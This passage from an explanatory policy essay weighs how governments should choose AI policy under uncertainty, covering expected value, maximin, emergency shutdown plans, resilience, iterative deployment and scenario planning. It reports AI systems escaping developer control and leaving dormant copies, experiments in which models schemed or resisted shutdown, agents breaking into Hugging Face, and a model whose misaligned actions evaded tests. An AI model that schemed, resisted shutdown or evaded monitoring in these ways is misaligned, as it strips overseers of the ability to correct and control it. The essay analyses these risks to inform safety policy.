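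In the invented example, suppose that a minister accepts the points in the table and gives the steady future 30%, but declines to say how likely the fast future is because nobody can know. If she then chooses Wait as the best bet, she is acting as though the chance of the fast future were below about 11%, and if she chooses Brake as the best bet, she is acting as though it were above about 58%. She might reply that she is following maximin or some other rule instead of betting, and philosophers dispute whether she must have a probability in mind if so. But most ministers who choose Wait would say that they think disaster unlikely. Tetlock's school would ask her to write "below 11%" in the cabinet paper, so that a colleague who thinks the chance is 30% can challenge it before the money is spent.

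## Preparing for the worst case

Defence planners often prepare for a war without first agreeing on a figure like the minister's 11%. Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They favour demanding scenarios partly because preparing for them often produces tools that also work in easier ones. A team that can isolate a data centre from a hostile AI system can probably also isolate it from ordinary criminals, but a team that has practised only for routine outages may be unable to do either.

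### Assuming the worst about AI

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, base their case on three surprises. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world pulled him back. Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Moscow so he could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. Chorev and Predd argue that officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly had no plan for the most difficult form they might take.

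They expect AI to become even more disruptive, perhaps within the current presidential term. They ask the US government to prepare for the policy trade-offs and geopolitical shifts it might face, be ready to change its strategy, and find practical steps to take now that would reduce the risks and make the country more competitive. Some of these steps may look unnecessary or infeasible today.

Despite the title, Chorev and Predd are arguing for a contingency plan, not forecasting a disaster. They therefore think their argument holds whether a leader expects AI to advance quickly or slowly. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 needs a plan for the upheaval. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away could be right and still face a crippling AI-assisted cyberattack, or a rival government that acts on the belief that it is about to build AGI. The three surprises are less useful for deciding how much to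 spend, because all of them happened. A fair count would include the crises that governments prepared for and never faced.

### Emergency plans for AI

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked out what US government plans for AI emergencies might contain. They describe three emergencies and examine how officials would detect each one, how officials could respond, and where there are gaps in preparedness.

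In the first scenario, a company uses an AI system to automate much of its AI research, progress speeds up until the staff no longer understand the experiments, and the system escapes their control. Wasil and colleagues want officials to catch this early by interviewing researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month, placing inspectors inside the companies as nuclear regulators do, and running a whistleblower hotline. They say that within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the government should halt work on the system, secure its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and bring together AI and national-security experts.

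In the second emergency, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. Officials can do little after the theft because nobody can recall a copied file, so nearly all the preparation has to come first, through secure data centres, isolated networks and strict limits on access. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with biological weapons, and users find a way around them. For all three emergencies, Wasil and colleagues recommend a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with triggers for activating them, and regular drills. The drills could resemble the crisis games described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).

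Wasil and colleagues say that they look for plausibility, not certainty, and they decline to argue for exact likelihoods. But calling a scenario plausible is already a judgement about its likelihood. They make such judgements when they call one detailed story of an AI takeover quite unlikely on its own, and when they defend their broader assumptions by pointing to the many leading researchers who find them credible. These judgements can be much coarser than a forecast, though. To put the theft of model weights on its list, a government only has to agree that the chance is not negligible, and advisers who put the chance at 5% and at 50% can agree on that.

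Later proposals deal with what to do once prevention has failed. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they never could. For recoverable accidents, such as groups of AI agents interacting too fast for anybody to supervise, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. If an AI system is deliberately working against human control, he proposes a planned escalation from closer monitoring and isolation to shutting down networks and, finally, cutting off electricity. Officials would also have to eliminate the threat before turning everything back on, since the system might have left dormant copies elsewhere.

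A government will hesitate to cut off the power if it thinks this would kill more people than the AI system would. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends secure food and drug supplies and backup power, which would make a shutdown survivable and so make a government more likely to order one in time. These measures resemble Build in the invented example, since they prepare for disaster without restricting AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the same approach for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, but they don't propose slowing it down. A government can therefore plan for the worst case while letting AI development continue at full speed.

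Governments have adopted only parts of this. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Chatham House, a London think tank, wants international bodies to have protocols ready so that they don't have to wait for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes.

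In November 2026 California's governor recommended a power to order immediate shutdowns in an emergency, and three members of Congress outlined a bill to create a narrower federal version. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that neither proposal was law and that the summaries don't specify what evidence would justify a shutdown. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, had already found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

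*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been working through what would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months, although OpenAI said it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The planning she describes is for a public and political revolt and consists mainly of educating members of Congress. For a company, the worst case includes losing its freedom to operate, so governments shouldn't assume that company plans will cover harms to the public, such as a hospital losing power.

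### The precautionary principle

Philosophers and lawyers call this approach the precautionary principle, which became prominent through environmental agreements. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Most of the emergency plans above fit this version. Stronger versions forbid a potentially harmful activity until its promoters show that it is safe, which for advanced AI would mean Brake or something stricter.

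The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precautions. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market to avoid side effects may let patients die of the disease it could treat.

Efforts to restrain AI could also cause serious harm. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that restricting the best models to governments and trusted parties may reduce some dangers but can make it easier for a few people to concentrate power. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that many US states wrote their emergency laws with floods and enemy attacks in mind, and that a governor could use them in an AI emergency to suspend regulations and commandeer property. It calls for objective triggers and for limits on the scope and duration of such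 powers. Even a justified shutdown could do harm. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that losing a model could disrupt work overnight at businesses that rely on it.

Sunstein is right that caution isn't always safe, but some worst cases are still worse than others. A planner can compare the worst result of restricting AI with the worst result of not restricting it. Lost growth is usually easier to recover than lost control, but the comparison is much closer if a slowdown might let a hostile state build superintelligence first, because that outcome could also be permanent.

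The planner still needs a reason to give the worst result so much weight. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers one in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), which borrows from John Rawls's theory of justice. Gardiner considers maximin reasonable when three conditions hold together:

- The planner has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The planner cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious plan guarantees.
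- The other plans have possible outcomes that the planner could not accept.

He adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic. Despite his criticism, Sunstein accepts something similar for catastrophes whose odds nobody can estimate, as long as the precautions don't cost too much or create catastrophic risks of their own.

Without such conditions, maximin leads to absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone with a poor job in New York and an offer of a good one in Chicago. The flight might crash, so under maximin she should keep the poor job. Gardiner's conditions rule out maximin here, because the move offers a large gain and the accident rate of airliners is well known.

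### Testing the conditions on AI

The first condition holds for only some AI risks. A bank can estimate how often AI-assisted fraud succeeds, and good forecasters can make useful predictions about next year's cyberattacks. But human extinction has no record to learn from, and researchers' estimates of its likelihood differ widely. The third condition clearly holds for such a disaster.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Climate policy meets it fairly well, if rich countries can cut emissions while giving up relatively little. Advanced AI might bring new medicines, cheap expert advice and much faster growth, and a planner who turns these down gives up a great deal. In the invented example, Brake guarantees 50 points, but Build could bring 85 and Wait 100.

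A defender of restraint can reply that it only delays the gains. If Brake lasted ten years and the benefits arrived afterwards, the country would lose ten years of them and keep the rest. That makes the loss smaller, though not for patients who die during the delay from diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

A less costly plan may also avoid the intolerable outcome. Suppose the country could recover from any result of 30 points or more, but not from a lower one. Then only Wait has an unacceptable outcome, because it scores 0 in the fast, dangerous future. Build never scores below 40. The government could reject Wait on Gardiner's grounds and choose between the other two plans by expected value. If the steady future had a 30% chance, the government would pick Build unless the chance of the fast future was above about 58%.

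If the country could not recover from anything below 45 points, Build would also fail the test and only Brake would pass. The scores are unchanged, so the choice depends on what the country could survive. Two people who both fear the worst case and agree on its probability may therefore disagree about restricting AI, because one of them thinks testers, secure facilities and emergency powers would be enough to get the country through it.

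### When there may be no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, think such preparations would not be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that engineers normally make a technology safe by learning from its failures. When a boiler bursts or a plane crashes, investigators find out why, and the next design is better. This works because people survive to investigate and try again, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive if an AI system capable of overpowering humanity had the wrong goals.

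Yudkowsky and Soares argue that testing is of limited help, because every safe test takes place while the system is still too weak to defeat humans. Its developers have to trust that the behaviour they saw then will continue once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair in space. They also think that developers' methods for shaping an AI system's goals are so crude that failure is likely. They want nobody to build superintelligence, and Soares wants the United States, China and other countries to cooperate in stopping it, a proposal that he and Bateman discuss in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025).

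Since Yudkowsky and Soares expect the disaster, they don't need maximin to justify a halt. But their point about second attempts matters even to someone who thinks disaster is far less likely. Wait scores 0 in the fast future because the government can't recover from its mistake. If it could change course after the first disaster, and Wait scored 35 instead, the expected value of Wait would be 88 − 65p, where p is the chance of the fast future and the steady future stays at 30%. The expected value of Build is 82 − 45p, so Build would beat Wait only if p were above 30%, rather than about 11%. An official who thinks the chance is 20% should therefore choose Wait if a second attempt is possible and Build if it isn't.

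Many people doubt that the first serious failure would also be the last. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people were able to investigate and respond. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about a rogue AI called Sable. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* finds this story less realistic than *AI 2027* because it relies more on a sudden jump in ability and less on a chain of gradually improving systems. The participant doesn't rule out such an outcome but expects some warning signs first. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the failures of weak systems are poor evidence about systems strong enough to take over. The Hugging Face incident fits both views, since the agents did real damage but had no prospect of taking over.

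Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control would be permanent but thinks that engineers can make them rarer. Robots could have hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation for commands, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. Such barriers rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system couldn't get around, and they might make a first failure very damaging rather than fatal. Somebody would have to install them beforehand, and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* draws the same general lesson about preparation from its research on AI crises. There is a little evidence that planning ahead helps, though it is second-hand and concerns a fairly small emergency. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* is a memo on preparing for a sudden AI crisis, and some people told its author that planning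 inspired by it was very useful in responding to the Hugging Face incident.

### Remote disasters and limited budgets

If a planner gives a disaster enormous weight, almost any expense to prevent it can look justified. If human extinction counts as a loss of a million points, removing a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth one point, and an imaginative adviser can think of a hundred such dangers. Sarma and colleagues concede that anybody can defend one more safety programme by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe.

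Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic removes many of these dangers. If there is no evidence for a disaster, somebody can usually invent an opposite story in which the precaution causes the disaster, and the planner has no reason to prefer either one. There is more evidence for loss of control over AI. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which AI systems schemed or resisted shutdown, and the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly permanent at 10%. Even if the true chance were a tenth of that, it would be 1%, far higher than one in a million.

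Governments can also limit costs by first buying things that help in many futures. Backup power, for example, is useful in a storm, a cyberattack or an AI shutdown. RAND calls investments "no regret" if they benefit a society whether or not a new risk materialises. To decide on costlier measures, such as a network of highly secure data centres or Brake, governments still need at least a rough estimate of the danger.

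## Expecting good outcomes and correcting mistakes

Emergency plans cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two ways to deal with risk. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it, as when a regulator bans a drug. Resilience means coping with a danger after it appears and learning from it. A country is more resilient if its drug companies can quickly develop treatments for a new disease. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

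Wildavsky had given his reasons in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that possible harms vastly outnumber those that have happened, and that guarding against all of them costs so much that small firms can't compete. Large organisations then take over and innovation slows. The country may have fewer accidents, but it handles surprises badly, because it has used its spare resources on prevention and relies on a few organisations that all respond in the same way. It also learns less, since fewer trials produce fewer mistakes to learn from. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have survived if people had demanded guarantees against error.

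Wildavsky also thought that cautious officials often count a danger twice. A risk assessment already includes how likely and how bad each outcome is, so adding extra caution at the end counts the bad outcomes again. In the invented example, an adviser who gives the fast, dangerous future a 20% chance finds that Build has an expected value of 73 and Brake 52. If she then recommends Brake to be safe, she needs a reason that isn't already included in the numbers. Gardiner could reply that for some AI dangers, nobody has reliable numbers.

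Wildavsky wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload a society's ability to respond, and he would still have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous harms. In energy policy he recommended variety, and he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. His argument is less favourable to AI companies than it first seems, because a country whose hospitals, banks and ministries all rely on the same two or three models lacks the variety he was counting on.

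### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, proposed an AI policy based on resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and because they expect its effects on the economy to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean trivial.

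They expect this delay because a better model changes little until firms turn it into products and people reorganise their work around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Safety problems slow adoption further. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes two causes of delay in such fields: developers have to wait for failures in real use to learn from, and people may not want to be guinea pigs.

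Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with lost jobs, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly. He thinks its dangers are different, because abilities can emerge that even the developers didn't expect. He also thinks governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

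Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agree that attackers don't have to wait for slow adoption, so on misuse they rely instead on the balance between attack and defence. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Yet these programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that such transitions are painless, since in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

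Kapoor and Narayanan also want to strengthen defenders through AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws in their software. Against biological attacks, they want better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. AI may make instructions easier to find, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so these measures would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

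In the invented example, this policy is a form of Build. Suppose better defences raised Build's result in the fast future from 40 to 50 at no extra cost. If the steady future has a 30% chance, Build would then have a higher expected value than Brake, however the remaining 70% is split between the slow and fast futures. Brake would also lose its advantage under maximin, since each plan's worst result would be 50. Much of the disagreement over restricting AI is about whether testing, patching and screening could do that much good if AI became fast and dangerous.

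Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested little in resilience so far. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and many local bodies to work together, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. They think this is why restrictions are tempting. The need for coordination also weakens their own proposal, because a government that adopts Build but never funds the hospitals will get the results of Wait.

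### The case against restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI "nonproliferation". Examples include licences for developers, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anybody can download. Nonproliferation worked reasonably well for nuclear weapons because they depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are widely known. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in 2026 that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best.

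They also think restrictions create weak points. If a country's safety depends on keeping a model out of the wrong hands, one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat the policy, and the damage will be greater if the country has neglected its other defences. If most products rely on the same few models, an attacker can exploit one flaw in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their staff will have the deep access that safety research needs.

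Kapoor and Narayanan accept some restrictions, but they ask for stronger justification when a measure responds to predicted harms instead of demonstrated ones, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and think it could give defenders time to prepare. Supporters of a slowdown make the same argument on a larger scale. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* (2026) suggests in its introduction that slowing AI could allow more time to improve security around biological laboratories and make AI systems safer. Delay can therefore help build resilience, if a government can enforce a useful delay with tolerable downsides.

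Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the restrictions would keep growing. They cite the US government's export controls on encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later undid these restrictions, and encryption became a foundation of online commerce. The example supports their point about overreach, but it also shows that a country can sometimes correct excessive caution.

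### Iterative deployment

AI companies' version of learning from mistakes is iterative deployment, in which they release increasingly capable systems in stages and use what goes wrong to make the next one safer. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommended it as the best way to bring AGI into existence, arguing that a gradual transition would let people adapt and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* added that real-world use had helped the company write more precise policies against harmful uses. Critics saw a promise to be careful later, which *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blog post from the same year, compared to an oil company pledging to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat.

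OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a fuller justification in 2025. If AGI arrives in a sudden leap, developers should treat today's models with far more caution than their abilities seem to require. If AGI is one of a series of steadily improving systems, developers learn to make each system safe by using the one before it. OpenAI wrote that it had taken the first view in 2019, when it held back its language model GPT-2, and that it now took the second.

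Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he said that the gradual release of GPT-2 had already been iterative. Fortune (2025) reported his larger complaint, that the new statement made OpenAI more inclined to release a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Releasing models in stages is a risky policy rather than a cautious one if other people have to show that a model is unsafe, instead of the developer having to show before each stage that it is safe.

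During 2026 OpenAI moved some way towards accepting that burden. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model that can work alone for long periods. After the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish, and then restored limited access. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, since no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. In September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level of cyber capability, and it strengthened the safeguards for the release.

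OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, adds a safety review before each stage and requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in an essay twelve days later. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before any company passes certain capability thresholds. The limits could change as safety techniques improve. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

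OpenAI still wants to learn from use, but its position now includes a good deal of anticipation, because a safety case has to come before the trial. If regulators demanded certainty, this requirement would become what Wildavsky called trial without error. OpenAI asks for less than certainty, and common standards for how much evidence is enough have only been proposed.

### Three kinds of optimism

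People who want AI development to continue at full speed often combine the claims that AI will be safe, that society will adapt, and that faster progress will save lives. Each claim could be true without the others, and different people hold different ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about safety. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously acts against its developer's or user's intent, a speculative risk, because research may yet show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They think deception by AI systems is an important engineering problem that developers can handle. OpenAI was more guarded in 2025. It wrote that it believed greater intelligence could help to align superintelligence, but that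 nobody had proved this. Altman and Brockman now say that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

Narayanan is also optimistic about adaptation. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said that people have a lot of collective agency in shaping how AI changes professions, the economy and democracy. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, he predicted radically different jobs and a great deal of adjustment, but no laboratory milestone that suddenly puts everybody out of work. Thompson shares some of this optimism about jobs but is not optimistic about safety. RAND's Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience and risk management should be at the centre of national AI strategy. Someone can agree with Jackson and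 still doubt that society will adapt unless governments prepare.

The claim about saving lives also goes back to Wildavsky. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, summarises his view that wealth protects people because it lets them buy healthier food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. On this view, a safety rule that makes a country poorer may kill people, and it should have to save more people than it kills. Altman and Brockman make a milder version of the argument when they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI and cite gains in medicine and science.

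This argument can justify a delay as well as oppose one. Suppose a country has 50 million people and advanced AI would prevent 100,000 deaths there each year. A one-year delay would then lead to 100,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of AI killing everybody by more than 0.2 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% could accept the delay if it removed more than a fiftieth of the danger, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could not, because removing all of the danger would reduce the chance by only 0.1 percentage points.

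The claim is also weaker if AI spreads slowly. If hospitals take ten years to adopt a new tool, then a six-month pause in work on more powerful models may cause few additional deaths in the near term, as long as hospitals keep adopting the models they already have. Removing obstacles to adoption might save more people than speeding up research.

Many people oppose slowing AI development for reasons that have little to do with optimism. In *Technology and Society*, the technology newsletter Stratechery calls Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal to pace AI development unrealistic and mostly a bid for political control of AI. Upadhyaya (2026), at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)* that the economic, military and geopolitical incentives are too strong for anybody to stop AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that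 people cannot control AI without technical breakthroughs, but it still opposes slowing America's defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that the US government preferred to regulate only after known harms or market failures, a preference an official could hold without expecting AI to turn out well.

### When people can correct mistakes

Correcting a mistake requires that people notice it, that it does limited damage and that they can reverse it. In the invented example, Wait becomes more attractive if the government can recover from its mistake. Suppose recovery would raise Wait's result in the fast future to 40, the same as Build. If all three conditions are certain to hold, Build is better only when the chance of the fast future exceeds 40%. If each condition has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is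 only 51%, and Build is better once the chance of the fast future exceeds about 17%.

Errors are easiest to notice when somebody can trace the harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. Cruise lost its licence after safety problems and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media. Critics also worry about AI systems that behave well only during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers can examine a system's internal workings and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier episodes, its new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company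 judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was evaluating its own system and looking for kinds of failure it had already seen.

Outsiders can now see a little more of what happens inside OpenAI. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not have the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

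Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an error by one AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They want to prevent this by spreading AI across many companies and products. That would help less if AI began to improve itself very quickly inside one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to design its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. An AI company can adopt its own tools without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

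Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks come mainly from deploying systems rather than developing them. Yet the behaviour that made OpenAI pause its long-running model occurred before any public release. Narayanan now says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. An August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, offers early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research on AI. METR's later estimate that AI development at Anthropic was running about twice as fast is compatible with that, since tools can speed up research long before they replace researchers.

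Even some of their opponents accept much of this view for the near term. In the joint statement *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), people from both sides agree that AI is mostly a normal technology until strong AGI emerges. A government can therefore rely on gradual correction for now, but may still need other plans in case AI stops being a normal technology. Sarma and colleagues warn against building plans around futures that are comfortable and merely seem probable.

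A developer can reverse an error most easily when it runs the model on its own computers. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026. Releasing a model's weights openly reduces a country's dependence on a few companies, but it makes a dangerous mistake harder to undo because nobody can recall the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing open release cautiously and staying ready to change course, because they recognise that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

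Yudkowsky and Soares would object that nobody may survive to change course. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. This reply works well for a clumsy system but less well for one that hides its aims, because Narayanan and Kapoor then have to rely on those aims being detected. A government unsure whether hidden aims would be detected could require less evidence of safety for a hosted model, which its developer can withdraw, than for one that anybody can download. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect somebody else to publish a comparable model within months, and would want the government to spend those months strengthening its defences.

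## Planning across several scenarios

How much time such a restriction would gain depends on how quickly other developers can copy the best models, and experts disagree about that too. Scenario planning lets a government prepare without settling the question first. Planners write a few distinct accounts of the future, called scenarios, some in which copying is easy and some in which it is hard, and work out how a proposed plan would do in each. Each scenario has to be plausible and internally consistent, but planners don't have to estimate how likely it is.

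### How the method works

Planners start from a decision, because it determines which parts of the future matter. The invented government is choosing between Wait, Build and Brake, so it needs to think about how fast AI will improve and how much harm AI could do, but it can ignore AI's effect on the film industry.

The planners then list the driving forces, the developments that will shape the result. For AI these include the supply of chips, investment, new research methods, public opinion and the rivalry between the United States and China. Some forces are fairly predictable and are the same in every scenario. Forces that are both important and hard to predict are called critical uncertainties.

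Next, the planners combine the possible outcomes of the critical uncertainties. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four combinations, and five give 32. Some combinations make no sense, such as AI that stays too unreliable to use and yet replaces most office workers. Planners choose a few of the rest, often three to five, that differ in ways that matter to the decision. They write a short history of how the world reached each one, which often exposes contradictions that are easy to miss in a list. In "scenario discovery", a computer finds the sets of futures in which a policy fails. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) tested this method on decision-makers in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*.

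Finally, the planners test the plan against each scenario, asking whether it still meets its aims, where it fails and what would fix it.

Listing the uncertainties separately can reveal a future that everybody had overlooked. In the invented example, slow progress does little harm and only fast progress is dangerous. A government that treated pace and harm as separate uncertainties would notice that AI could also improve slowly and do a lot of harm. Suppose Wait scores 40 in that future and Build scores 70. The advisers gave slow progress a 60% chance. If half of that chance belongs to the harmful version, the expected value of Wait falls from 78 to 60 and that of Build falls from 77.5 to 73. Build is then better by 13 points, whereas the government had been about to choose Wait by half a point.

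### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn developed scenario planning at RAND in the 1950s. He described possible futures, including nuclear wars, in stories written as if by people living in them. In France, Gaston Berger developed a similar method for public policy, but put more emphasis on describing a desirable future and working towards it. Royal Dutch Shell took up scenarios in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and Pierre Wack's team there considered a future in which oil-producing countries forced up the price of oil. When the price jumped in 1973, Shell responded well, and other companies became interested. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies said they used scenarios, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

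The Shell case shows that a large company can take an unwelcome future seriously before it arrives, but not that scenarios usually improve results. Shell was one company in one crisis, and nobody knows how it would have done without scenarios. Much of the story also comes from Wack and others who worked on planning at Shell. Companies whose scenarios missed the crisis, or led them to waste money, had little reason to publicise those failures.

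The same goes for a smaller success described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*. A credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron considered scenarios in which it could not rely on Enron for growth. It reduced its dependence and survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. Paul Schoemaker, who wrote some of the most cited articles on scenario planning, has called the evidence for its usefulness anecdotal. One field study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to take up scenario planning.

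### Five British scenarios for 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, gives British departments a common set of AI futures to plan with. It updates a set from 2023, for which more than 70 experts helped the office identify five critical uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes. These gave 32 combinations. The office checked every outcome against every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

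In 2026 the office rewrote the evidence and all the scenarios. It also made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. The other five are how capable AI becomes, how many companies and countries have access to the best systems, how secure and controllable AI is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty. The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so AI that scores 1 for capability is still much more capable than AI was in early 2026.

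| Progress by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
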